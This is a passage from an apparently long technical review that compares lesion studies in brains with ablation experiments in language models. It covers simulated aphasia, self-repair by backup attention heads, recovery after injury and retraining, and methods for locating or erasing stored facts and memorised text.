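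CLAMP reached its target in 54 of 66 cases, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. Because the classifier had guided the search, its labels alone would be weak evidence, but human experts agreed with them for 90% of the damaged models' answers in the first seven models tested. The resemblance can still be hard to see. After losing 101 heads, one model told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", which the classifier labeled as very likely Broca's aphasia.

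For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia typically shared about half of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. If removing a head made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer look more like Wernicke's too. In people, the two syndromes tend to follow damage to different parts of the brain.

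The targeted type of aphasia also did not carry over from Cinderella to other subjects. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia has it when talking about other subjects too. The damaged models still did worse than intact ones on short questions about comprehension and repetition, typically getting 4 of 15 right, compared with 8.5 before the damage.

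The search may have made the lesions more fragile than necessary. It stopped as soon as the classifier's probability passed 50%, then restored every head it could without going below that level. It also judged each lesion on a single answer. Searching for heads whose removal produces the same type on many prompts at once would better test whether such a lesion exists.

The team could also make models imitate patients without damaging them. They averaged a model's activations while it processed transcripts from people with one type of aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the activations of the intact model. On new prompts, the classifier recognised the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. An intact model can therefore produce text that resembles aphasic speech, so the resemblance alone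 is poor evidence that something inside a model has broken as it would in a brain.

### Does the depth of the damage matter?

In the dyslexia networks, the location of a lesion affected the proportions of visual and semantic errors. Two of the new studies looked for a similar pattern in language models:

| Location of damage | Yang and colleagues, picture naming | Roll and colleagues, text |
|---|---|---|
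| Early layers | Mostly no response | Missing grammatical words and endings, unclear meaning, neologisms |
| Middle layers | Semantic errors, especially in the later part | Distorted words and false starts, most common about 60% of the way through |
| Late layers | Correct answers under mild noise, neologisms under heavy noise | Almost no effect after about 70% of the way through |

Both studies found that early damage did the most harm. LLaVA named 20% of the pictures correctly on average when the first block was damaged, and 72% when the last one was. This makes sense because every later block depends on what the early blocks produce. For the same reason, a severe deficit after early damage doesn't mean that language is concentrated there.

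Yang and colleagues found neologisms mainly after damage to late layers, but Roll and colleagues found them after damage to fairly early ones. The method of damage may explain the difference. Setting a late matrix to zero only removes its contribution to the residual stream, but heavy noise adds large errors to the stream just before the model outputs a word, which could easily produce a nonword. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both methods to the same model.

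The pattern in the text study should also be interpreted cautiously because Roll and colleagues scaled each symptom to its own peak. Symptoms affecting the sounds of words appeared at an average rate of only 0.2%, but this scaling makes their peak look as prominent as a common symptom's.

### What the studies disagree about

The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues searched for the damage that best reproduced a patient's error counts, to see whether any could. Roll and colleagues damaged many different parts of the model and did not select among the results. Most lesions could well look nothing like aphasia while a few match any given patient. The October study found something similar within individual models. A search could find a lesion that produced the right type of error for one answer, but the same lesion almost never produced it elsewhere.

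Researchers disagree about how to interpret a resemblance between damaged models and people with aphasia. Yifan Wang and colleagues see it as a reason to use language models as simulated patients, and think mixture-of-experts models are especially promising because their parts are more specialised. Roll and colleagues argue that if aphasia syndromes followed from the structure of language itself, damaged models should show them too. The models mostly don't, so they attribute the syndromes to the way the human brain learns and organises language.

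That argument would be stronger if the models' task were closer to a human speaker's. People plan and pronounce words in real time, whereas a language model chooses pieces of text. A model may lack a symptom of disturbed pronunciation simply because it never pronounces anything, so the symptom's absence is little evidence of how the brain organises grammar or meaning. The same is true of the missing formal errors in the picture-naming study.

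### Could a damaged model stand in for a patient?

Yang and colleagues hope that language models could become "digital twins" of people with aphasia, on which therapists could try out treatments, but they acknowledge that they have not shown this. Similar answers on one test don't mean that the model and the patient make errors for the same reasons, and the model might respond differently to therapy.

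Their own results suggest that a patient's errors don't identify a particular kind of damage. For one patient, two ways of choosing the best setting gave different lesions. One applied the lowest level of noise to 10% of the units in block 10, and the other applied much more noise to 30% of the units in block 34. Both reproduced at least six of the patient's seven counts. If two lesions this different can fit the same person equally well, therapists have no basis for choosing which one to treat.

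Testing other abilities might help choose between them. A twin fitted to someone's naming errors should also predict, without further fitting, how well that person repeats words or understands sentences. Naming alone would be a poor basis for a twin in any case. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 382 stroke survivors in which naming alone missed about 37% of those with impaired repetition and comprehension.

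Researchers have met this standard before with a much simpler model. In 1997 Gary Dell and colleagues fitted a small picture-naming network to the errors of 21 people with aphasia. They then used the fitted networks to predict other results, including how well patients could repeat single words and how their errors changed as they recovered, and the predictions largely held. Language models can do far more kinds of task, so researchers could also test such predictions on conversation, stories and comprehension. So far, none of these studies has fitted a damaged language model to a patient on one task and then predicted the same patient's performance on another.

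## Do the surviving parts make up for the loss?

The language models in the aphasia studies did not recover after they were lesioned, whereas most people with aphasia improve to some extent in the months after a stroke. Three processes can produce good performance after damage, and a test score alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

Other parts of the system may compensate immediately, without any change in their connections. Connections may also change afterwards, so that the system learns to do without the missing part. A person or animal may also do the same task in a different way. For example, rats with damage to the motor cortex can relearn to grab food pellets through a slot, but slow-motion video shows that they twist their whole body to make up for a movement their paw no longer makes. Some people who can't recognise whole words after a stroke read by naming the letters one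 at a time. They may get nearly every word right, but longer words take them more time, with each extra letter adding to the delay.

### Self-repair in language models

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The parts of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate roughly how much each part adds directly to the score of the right answer.

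Suppose an attention head adds 3.0 points. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 3.0. If the score falls by only 1.2, changes in later parts have made up the other 1.8:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the part's direct contribution = −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8

This immediate compensation, with the weights fixed, is called self-repair. It is surprising because later parts often use the output of earlier ones. Removing a head should disrupt those later parts too, so the drop should be larger than the 3.0 points that the head adds directly.

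McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected such extra losses in a 7-billion-parameter model but mostly found the opposite. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the right answer than before. They named this effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

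McGrath and colleagues found such backups in a model trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout therefore cannot be a general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training might occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head at one word and hardly at all for the same head at the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

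### Three explanations

Part of the compensation comes from normalisation, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size before calculating its final scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by its smaller size magnifies what is left. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 3. Removing the head leaves 12, but if the stream also shrinks by 5%, the final score is 12/0.95, or about 12.6. The model has recovered about 0.6 points although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they regard this figure as rough.

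A second mechanism, called anti-erasure, could fully explain the first example. Suppose the head adds 3.0 points and a later unit responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2. Without the head's output, the later unit subtracts nothing, so removing the head lowers the score by only 1.2. The calculation gives 1.8 points of self-repair even though no other part has taken over the head's work.

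A small number of units did much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one head and looked at the 2% of tokens where it had contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single unit in the last feed-forward layer compensated for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. But the units varied with the text. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten most helpful in more than 16% of the cases examined.

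Their third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, comes closer to what people usually mean by a backup. Several heads can do the same job. The first to detect that the job is needed does it and leaves a signal that it is done, which makes later heads do less. If the first head is missing, there is no signal, so a later head does the job. Some heads do contribute less when researchers feed their own output back into them, as the hypothesis predicts. But heads that continue repeated sequences seem to have no such replacements, so the hypothesis can't cover every job.

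### Backups that matter

Two studies from 2026 tested these ideas more closely, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) revisited a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the name to the output, and researchers had previously identified eight possible backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

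To test whether the backups' increased activity sustained the answer, the researchers removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their values from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57, bringing the total loss to about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. Their response therefore prevented about two thirds of the damage.

When the team fixed normalisation at its original values, the backups kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so normalisation did not explain the effect. The effect was also specific to the heads removed. The team ranked every head by how much more its loss mattered once the main heads were gone, and a true backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time. When the team instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, this figure was about 40%, no better than guessing.

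The evidence is weaker beyond this task. In 11 of 12 further tests, the ranking agreed at least slightly with a direct measure of which heads compensated, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no part of a model switches on in response to an ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core units in steps, called doses, instead of just deleting the units. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite answer.

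If a later unit were an emergency backup, its contribution should stay the same as the signal weakens and then rise once it passes some threshold. If the unit always responds in proportion to the core, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = *a* + *g* × dose

With *a* = 0.4 and *g* = −1.4, the unit contributes −1.0 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.4. Someone who compared only these two states would credit the unit with 1.4 points of repair, although the same rule produces both values.

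Of the 81 later parts that the core units could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose. In 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights, the contribution fell as the dose rose. The other 16 reinforced the core's signal. The researchers fitted a straight line to each part's contribution at three doses, then used it to predict the contribution at two doses in between. The typical error was about 9% of the part's range, which fits a smooth response better than an abrupt switch, though a gentle curve might have fitted the data equally well.

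The method also shows how much an ordinary ablation depends on the input. Suppose a core unit's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The halfway value of 3 is a dose of 0, and each change of 1 in activation changes the dose by 1. Setting the unit to zero is therefore a dose of −3, which makes the statement look far more false than its false counterpart. The same ablation would give a different dose for another pair of statements. Uncontrolled doses could well be one cause of the word-to-word variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, though Ahmad and colleagues didn't set out to explain it.

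Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backups merely release an opposition that was already there. This is compatible with the finding that the backups prevent most of the loss. Gong and colleagues showed that the response of these heads sustains the answer, while Ahmad and colleagues asked whether the response is a special reaction to damage. In a network with fixed weights, every part keeps applying the same rule to whatever input it receives, so the model does not detect an injury. Other parts may still have thresholds, because the dose study used one kind of question and tested only parts whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity.

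### Layers that cancel each other in normal use

A more general opposition between layers may contribute to self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream when models process text normally. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. This effect emerged only during training. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

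If a layer adds 10 units in some direction and the next layer subtracts 3 in response, removing the first layer reduces the total by only 7, because the subtraction disappears too. This would produce some compensation even if no layer held a backup of another.

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) doubt that the cancellation is selective. In most current models, each feed-forward unit has a gate that controls how much of its signal gets through. When closed, the usual gates still let through a small negative fraction of the signal. Many units write back in much the same direction as they read, so with their gates closed they subtract a little of what they have read. Across all such units, the next feed-forward layer removed on average 15 to 46% of anything written to the stream, whether or not it came from the previous layer.

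To test this, the researchers continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of its gates. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to +0.02, where negative values mean cancellation. The same amount of training with normal gates left it at −0.17, so the cancellation in that model depended on the shape of the gate. This is good evidence that not every cancellation is a correction, but it doesn't show how much of self-repair has the same cause.

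### A plan held in both hemispheres

Brains can also compensate for a loss too quickly for learning to explain it. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait for about a second, and then lick left or right. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, showed which way a mouse would lick.

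The researchers used light to silence this area in one hemisphere for part of the wait. When they stopped, the aspects of the activity that predicted the lick soon returned to the course they would otherwise have taken, but others didn't. The mice still mostly licked the correct way. When they silenced both hemispheres, the information about the coming lick did not return. The researchers concluded that each hemisphere can restore the plan in the other. After they cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each side could still hold a plan by itself.

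The recovery in mice resembles self-repair in language models because it is immediate and requires no practice. But in the mice, the silenced neurons themselves returned to their normal activity once the light was off, with help from a copy elsewhere. In a language model, the experimenter holds the ablated part at its false value throughout, and only the final score recovers. Because a transformer has no loops, a later backup also can't restore an earlier part's activity while the model processes the same token.

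### Retraining the parts that are left

Much larger recoveries are possible when the weights can change, as Meyes and colleagues found with their image network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez trained small language models to pick out names in a text, removed the units most involved in a particular concept, such as places, and trained the models again. Performance returned quickly, and the concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in units that had already responded to related things. Engineers who delete units to remove dangerous knowledge may therefore find that it returns with further training.

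Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used retraining as a model of therapy for aphasia. They replaced the weights of each of the 1,024 experts in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with random numbers, one expert at a time, to see which mattered for grammar and which for meaning. They then damaged about a hundred of the most important experts for one ability or the other, leaving out a few that mattered greatly for both. They kept the damaged experts fixed and trained the undamaged ones on everyday conversations.

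| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Retrained on similar test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: choosing the correct sentence of two | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Meaning: agreement with people about how similar two sentences are | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 0.619 |

Retraining through conversation restored about 44% of the lost performance in grammar and about 25% in meaning. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test, and the scores for meaning are correlations. The model's writing also improved. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar repeated "classic" five times in a row, but after retraining its answer began with toasting some bread.

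These gains may not all be recovery. Wang and colleagues do not report what the same training would have done for the intact model. If training on conversation had raised the intact model's grammar score from 75 to 83%, the damaged model's eight-point gain would be no larger. The last column makes this a serious possibility, because training on similar items took the damaged model well beyond its original level, and the improvement beyond that level must be new learning. The model may even have found another way of doing the task. The grammar test builds its sentences from templates, so a network could learn which patterns mark the wrong sentence without regaining the ability to write grammatically.

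### Predicting how patients respond to therapy

A much smaller network has passed a stricter test by predicting the progress of people it had not been fitted to. *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* (Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2021) studied 13 Spanish-English bilinguals with aphasia after a stroke. Each had received word-finding therapy in one of the two languages.

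The network, BiLex, has a vocabulary of 638 nouns, with one map of units for their meanings, one for their sounds in English and one for their sounds in Spanish. The researchers trained a separate copy for each patient, matching how much of each language the patient had used before the stroke. They then deleted a growing circle of units from each map until the copy did as badly as the patient at naming pictures and judging meanings. Next they retrained it on 30 words in the language of therapy, in cycles that corresponded to the patient's sessions.

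The retraining was controlled by six settings, such as how fast connections changed. The team chose the settings that fit the progress of 12 patients, used them to predict the progress of the thirteenth, and repeated this for every patient. From the fourth session on, the predictions accounted for 54 to 82% of the differences between patients' scores in the treated language. They were also more accurate than ones based only on each patient's starting score and number of sessions.

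Predictions for the untreated language were less accurate. Some patients improved in it, and the network generally underestimated by how much. It also predicted no improvement for two patients who did improve a little. To match their symptoms, the researchers had deleted almost all the units in one map, so few were left to retrain. Either these patients had kept more ability than their scores suggested, or they recovered by a route that the network lacked.

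These results are a promising start, but they come from only 13 patients, whose treatment had ended. Grasemann and colleagues were already testing BiLex more directly in a randomised trial, in which some patients receive therapy in the language the network recommends and others receive it in their other language.

### A song that returned without practice

Some recovery doesn't depend on practice, unlike therapy and retraining. In *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large-scale neuronal perturbation*, Bo Wang, Torok and colleagues (2024) used a genetic method to disrupt most of the excitatory neurons in HVC, the area that controls song, in adult zebra finches. The change was lasting, unlike the effect of the drug in the earlier experiments on Nif. The birds' songs became badly degraded but returned to normal within two weeks.

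The researchers prevented some birds from singing during this period, so the birds could not hear their mistakes and correct them. Their songs still improved substantially. Neighbouring neurons that the treatment had not altered were now receiving stronger excitatory input. The team thinks neurons adjusted their connections to restore their usual level of activity, a process called homeostatic plasticity.

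Suppose a neuron normally receives ten equal signals and loses four of them. If it strengthens the other six by two thirds, its total input returns to normal. It needs no information about the song to do this. The message gets through again if the surviving signals also carry it, but any information unique to the lost signals stays lost even though the total recovers. This kind of rule should work best in circuits where many neurons do similar jobs.

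### Has the cortex reorganised?

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute an account of recovery often found in textbooks, in which one part of the cortex takes over the job of another. They accept that connections strengthen and that people recover, but argue that a cortical area doesn't acquire a kind of processing it had no capacity for before the injury.

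In a classic 1984 study, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated one or two fingers from adult monkeys. Months later, the patch of cortex that had responded to the missing fingers responded to the neighbouring fingers. Makin and Krakauer object to how researchers draw maps of the cortex, which usually label each spot with the body part that excites it most.

A spot on the map might have a response of 10 to the index finger and 4 to the middle finger, so it is labelled "index". If the index finger is lost, the strongest remaining response is the 4, and the label changes to "middle" even if no connection has changed. The weaker input may also grow stronger over time, but in Makin and Krakauer's view this only enhances a response that was already there. Their argument therefore closely resembles the one about counterweights in language models.

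Later evidence from amputees supports them. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), a team that included Makin, scanned three people's brains before they had an arm amputated and for up to five years afterwards. When they tried to move their missing fingers, the pattern of brain activity was still much like the one before amputation. The area for the lips had not spread into the area for the hand, although earlier comparisons between amputees and other people had suggested that it does.

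The strongest counterevidence comes from people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. Their visual cortex responds to touch and speech, and at least some of them seem to need it to read Braille. In 2000 Hamilton and colleagues described one such woman, who had been an expert Braille reader until strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides. Afterwards she could no longer read Braille, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise unaffected.

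Makin and Krakauer reply that the visual cortex has access to such information in sighted people too. In an experiment by Merabet and colleagues (2008), sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. The response disappeared within a day of removing the blindfold, too quickly for long new connections to have grown and withered.

Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) disagree in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. They point out that the visual cortex of people born blind responds even to the grammar of sentences, which is hard to describe as ordinary visual processing with a different input. They agree that the connections present at birth limit what an area can become, but think the same area of an infant's cortex can develop very different functions within those limits.

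Much of the dispute therefore concerns what counts as a new function, and the evidence differs with the age at which the loss occurs. Makin and Krakauer's explanation seems to account for the changes in the maps of adults who lose a limb or part of the cortex. For people who have never seen, it assumes that the visual cortex could have processed grammar all along, which nobody has a good way to test in an infant.

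### What a frozen network cannot do

An injured brain changes in ways that an artificial network with fixed weights can't. Its neurons adjust their excitability, surviving synapses grow stronger, and the patient learns from practice. The artificial network can only pass altered signals through the same connections, so ablating the same attention head and entering the same text a year later will produce the same loss.

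A frozen language model can briefly imitate a change of strategy. A damaged model may do better if the prompt contains worked examples or tells it to proceed in small steps. But this help exists only in the activations and is lost when the researcher starts a new text.

Letting the weights change makes the comparison closer but not exact. Ordinary retraining compares the network's output with correct answers, and the finches that were kept from singing had no such answers. To imitate the finches, researchers would have to give the units of a damaged network a rule for restoring their own activity and run the network without training examples. Bo Wang and colleagues did this in a small simulation of a song circuit, and the simulated sequence of activity recovered.

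## Can ablation show which weights hold a fact?

The experiments so far removed parts of a network to see which abilities failed. A researcher could look for a single fact the same way, by deleting each weight of a language model in turn and asking for the capital of France after each deletion. A model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion tests per fact, and the tests would miss any fact that the model stores twice. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, starting with ways to estimate a weight's importance without removing it.

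### Predicting the damage

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) describes a way to shrink networks by deleting the weights that matter least. Its measure of importance, called saliency, combines a weight's size with the network's sensitivity to changes in it, because even a small weight can matter a great deal if that sensitivity is high.

Imagine a graph of the network's error against the value of one weight. After training, the weight sits at the bottom of a valley. If the valley is wide and flat, the weight can change a lot before the error rises much. If the valley is narrow, even a small change is costly. Curvature measures how sharply the valley bends upwards. Near the bottom, the valley is roughly a parabola, and deleting a weight *w* moves it all the way from *w* to 0, so

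expected rise in error ≈ ½ × curvature × *w*²

| Weight | Curvature | Expected rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 |

Deleting the smaller weight does four times as much harm.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that the parabola is still accurate when a weight is set to zero. It also assumes that the effects of several deletions add up, which is often wrong. Suppose the error is ½(*u* − *v*)², and both weights are 2. Each weight has a curvature of 1 and a saliency of 2, so the formula predicts that deleting both will raise the error by 4. But the error stays at zero, because the two weights were cancelling each other. The formula can also underestimate the harm, because some losses appear only when two parts are removed together, as with the paired units in the digit network of Meyes and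 colleagues.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their predictions on a network that read handwritten digits, with about 2,600 adjustable weights. The predicted errors closely matched the actual errors until the researchers had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that the predictions became less accurate, partly because of interactions between weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency still did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights. Hassibi and Stork included the interactions in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1992). They compared three methods on a tiny network trained to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on, and only theirs deleted the correct weights every time.

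Saliency works well for pruning but poorly for finding facts, because it measures how much removing a weight would change the average error over all the training data. As with the unit that responded to beds, removing a weight needed for only one rare fact hardly changes the average, so the weight looks dispensable. To find the weights that hold a fact, researchers have to test the network on that fact.

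### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues gave BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each unit in the feed-forward layers, they estimated how much the probability of the right answer would change as the unit's activation rose in small steps from zero to its normal value. They called a unit a knowledge neuron if the estimated increase was large for several wordings of the same fact.

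They found about four such units per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to units chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

These units evidently influence the answer, but the answer kept most of its probability without them. The model may also have stored the fact elsewhere, or later parts of the model may have compensated for their loss. In 2024 Niu and colleagues reported that the same search also finds units for grammatical patterns, such as using "these" before a plural noun. The units might therefore encode only which words tend to go together, rather than facts.

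### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a different method, causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model gives "Seattle" a high probability. In the second, the researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation pattern, at one layer and one word, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.60 to 0.05 with the noise and rises to 0.35 with the restoration, restoring that pattern has recovered 0.30.

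In the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of feed-forward layers near the middle had a strong effect, especially at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in this example). Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts about the subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, and it also gave this answer when the prompt was worded differently.

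In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues studied a model with 6 billion parameters and found almost no relationship between the layer where tracing located a fact and how well edits to that fact worked there. If tracing showed where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at that layer. Some layers were better to edit than others, but they tended to be the same layers for every fact, wherever tracing had located it. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

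### Why the tests disagree

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary, causal tracing tests whether restoring its state is sufficient to bring an answer back, and editing tests whether changing its weights can change the answer. A simple example shows how the three can come apart. Suppose that layers 5 and 6 each add 4 points to the score for "Seattle", that "Rome" has 1 point from elsewhere, and that layer 9 plays no part in the answer:

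| | Seattle | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 8 | 1 |
| Layer 5 removed | 4 | 1 |
| Layers 5 and 6 removed | 0 | 1 |
| Only layer 5 restored | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 9 edited to add 10 points to "Rome" | 8 | 11 |

Layer 5 is sufficient but not necessary for the answer "Seattle", because restoring it alone brings the answer back, but the model still gives that answer without it. The edit works best at layer 9, even though that layer never held the fact, because any layer can add to the residual stream and outweigh what the other layers add.

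Causal tracing also restores activations, not weights. The residual stream at layer 15 contains the output of all earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back an answer that depends on weights much earlier in the network. Neuroscientists looking for memory traces in animals also test necessity and sufficiency in separate experiments.

### Using curvature to remove memorised text

A rare fact barely affects a model's average error, so it is hard to find by saliency. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of the weights that matter least on average, and the model stopped reciting most of the text it had memorised.

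Earlier studies had linked memorisation with high curvature, because a slight change to the right weights makes a model lose a memorised passage. But each passage is sensitive to a different direction, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 50 in a direction of their own. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.05. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 2 for each, still averages 2. Shared skills should therefore lie in directions of high average curvature, and memorised passages in directions of low average curvature.

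A table of every interaction between 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it with a method called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix, they recorded the numbers going in and how sensitive the error was to each number coming out. They then found the main directions in each set of records and measured their strengths. Pairing an input direction with an output direction gives a pattern of weights that responds to the first and writes to the second. Multiplying the strengths of the two directions gives an estimate of the curvature for that pattern.

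For example, if the input directions have strengths of 4 and 1 and the output directions have strengths of 3 and 1, multiplying each input strength by each output strength gives 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The edit keeps the pairs with the highest products until they make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. With a share of 60%, it would keep only the pair with a product of 12, since 12/20 = 60%.

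The researchers used this share on OLMo-2 7B, editing two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested the model on passages from its training data and on historical quotations. Before the edit, it could recite nearly all of them. For each passage, the model received the first 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48 exactly. For each quotation, it had to produce the last eight.

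| Edit | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses examples of text the model should forget to learn which weights to delete. It worked well on passages similar to those examples but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit doesn't need such examples, although the researchers did use some to choose which layers to edit.

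The singular-value edit uses no data and removes the directions that contribute least to the weight matrix. In the 7B model it did about as well as the curvature edit, so that result is not strong evidence that curvature is the right way to find memorised text. Curvature did better in a 1B model, which recited 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after the singular-value edit.

The best evidence for curvature comes from an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorizing them. After either edit, it gave 3.5% of these images their false labels, down from 82%. It gave 66.5% of them their true labels after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. The curvature edit also raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

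### Facts, sums and logic

The researchers then tested what else the language model had lost:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's score on trivia questions fell from 78% to 65%. When it received a relevant encyclopedia page with each question, its score fell only from 76% to 72%, so it could still understand the questions and find answers. Accuracy generally fell more for rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% of its original value for the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. This fits the idea that flat directions hold knowledge the model seldom uses. The ranking by rarity is only approximate because it came from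 a model with different training data.

The loss in mathematics could be surprisingly specific. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, and then answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised sums as if they were facts or whether exact calculation depends on precise directions that few other tasks use.

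General damage to the model might also hurt arithmetic first, since one wrong digit spoils the answer. The comparison with BalancedSubnet counts against this explanation. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 90% of its score on mathematical word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. But BalancedSubnet also made the model produce nonsense on some texts, which may account for much of its higher perplexity. Deleting random directions until perplexity rose by the same amount would be a better control.

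The scores for logic may also look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points on many of the tests. On formal fallacies, where the model decides whether an argument is valid, the score fell from 54% to 52%. The model kept 96% of its score but lost half of its small margin over guessing. Other results are more convincing evidence that logic survived the edit, such as the rise from 76% to 81% in evaluating logical expressions. But the edit did impair some tasks in the same set of reasoning tests, such as counting objects, where the score fell from 62% to 40%.

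The experiment links factual recall to directions that matter little on average. But it removes many of those directions at once, so it can't show which of them hold a particular fact.

### Dividing weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to separate a network's weights into components that each do one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use the example of the fact that the sky is blue, which a model might store across many units in several layers. They argue that one pattern of weights should still implement the fact, and that removing this pattern should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

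A layer with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two outputs shows why such a component need not match any single weight:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3*x* + *y* | *x* + 3*y* |
| Component A | 2*x* + 2*y* | 2*x* + 2*y* |
| Component B | *x* − *y* | −*x* + *y* |

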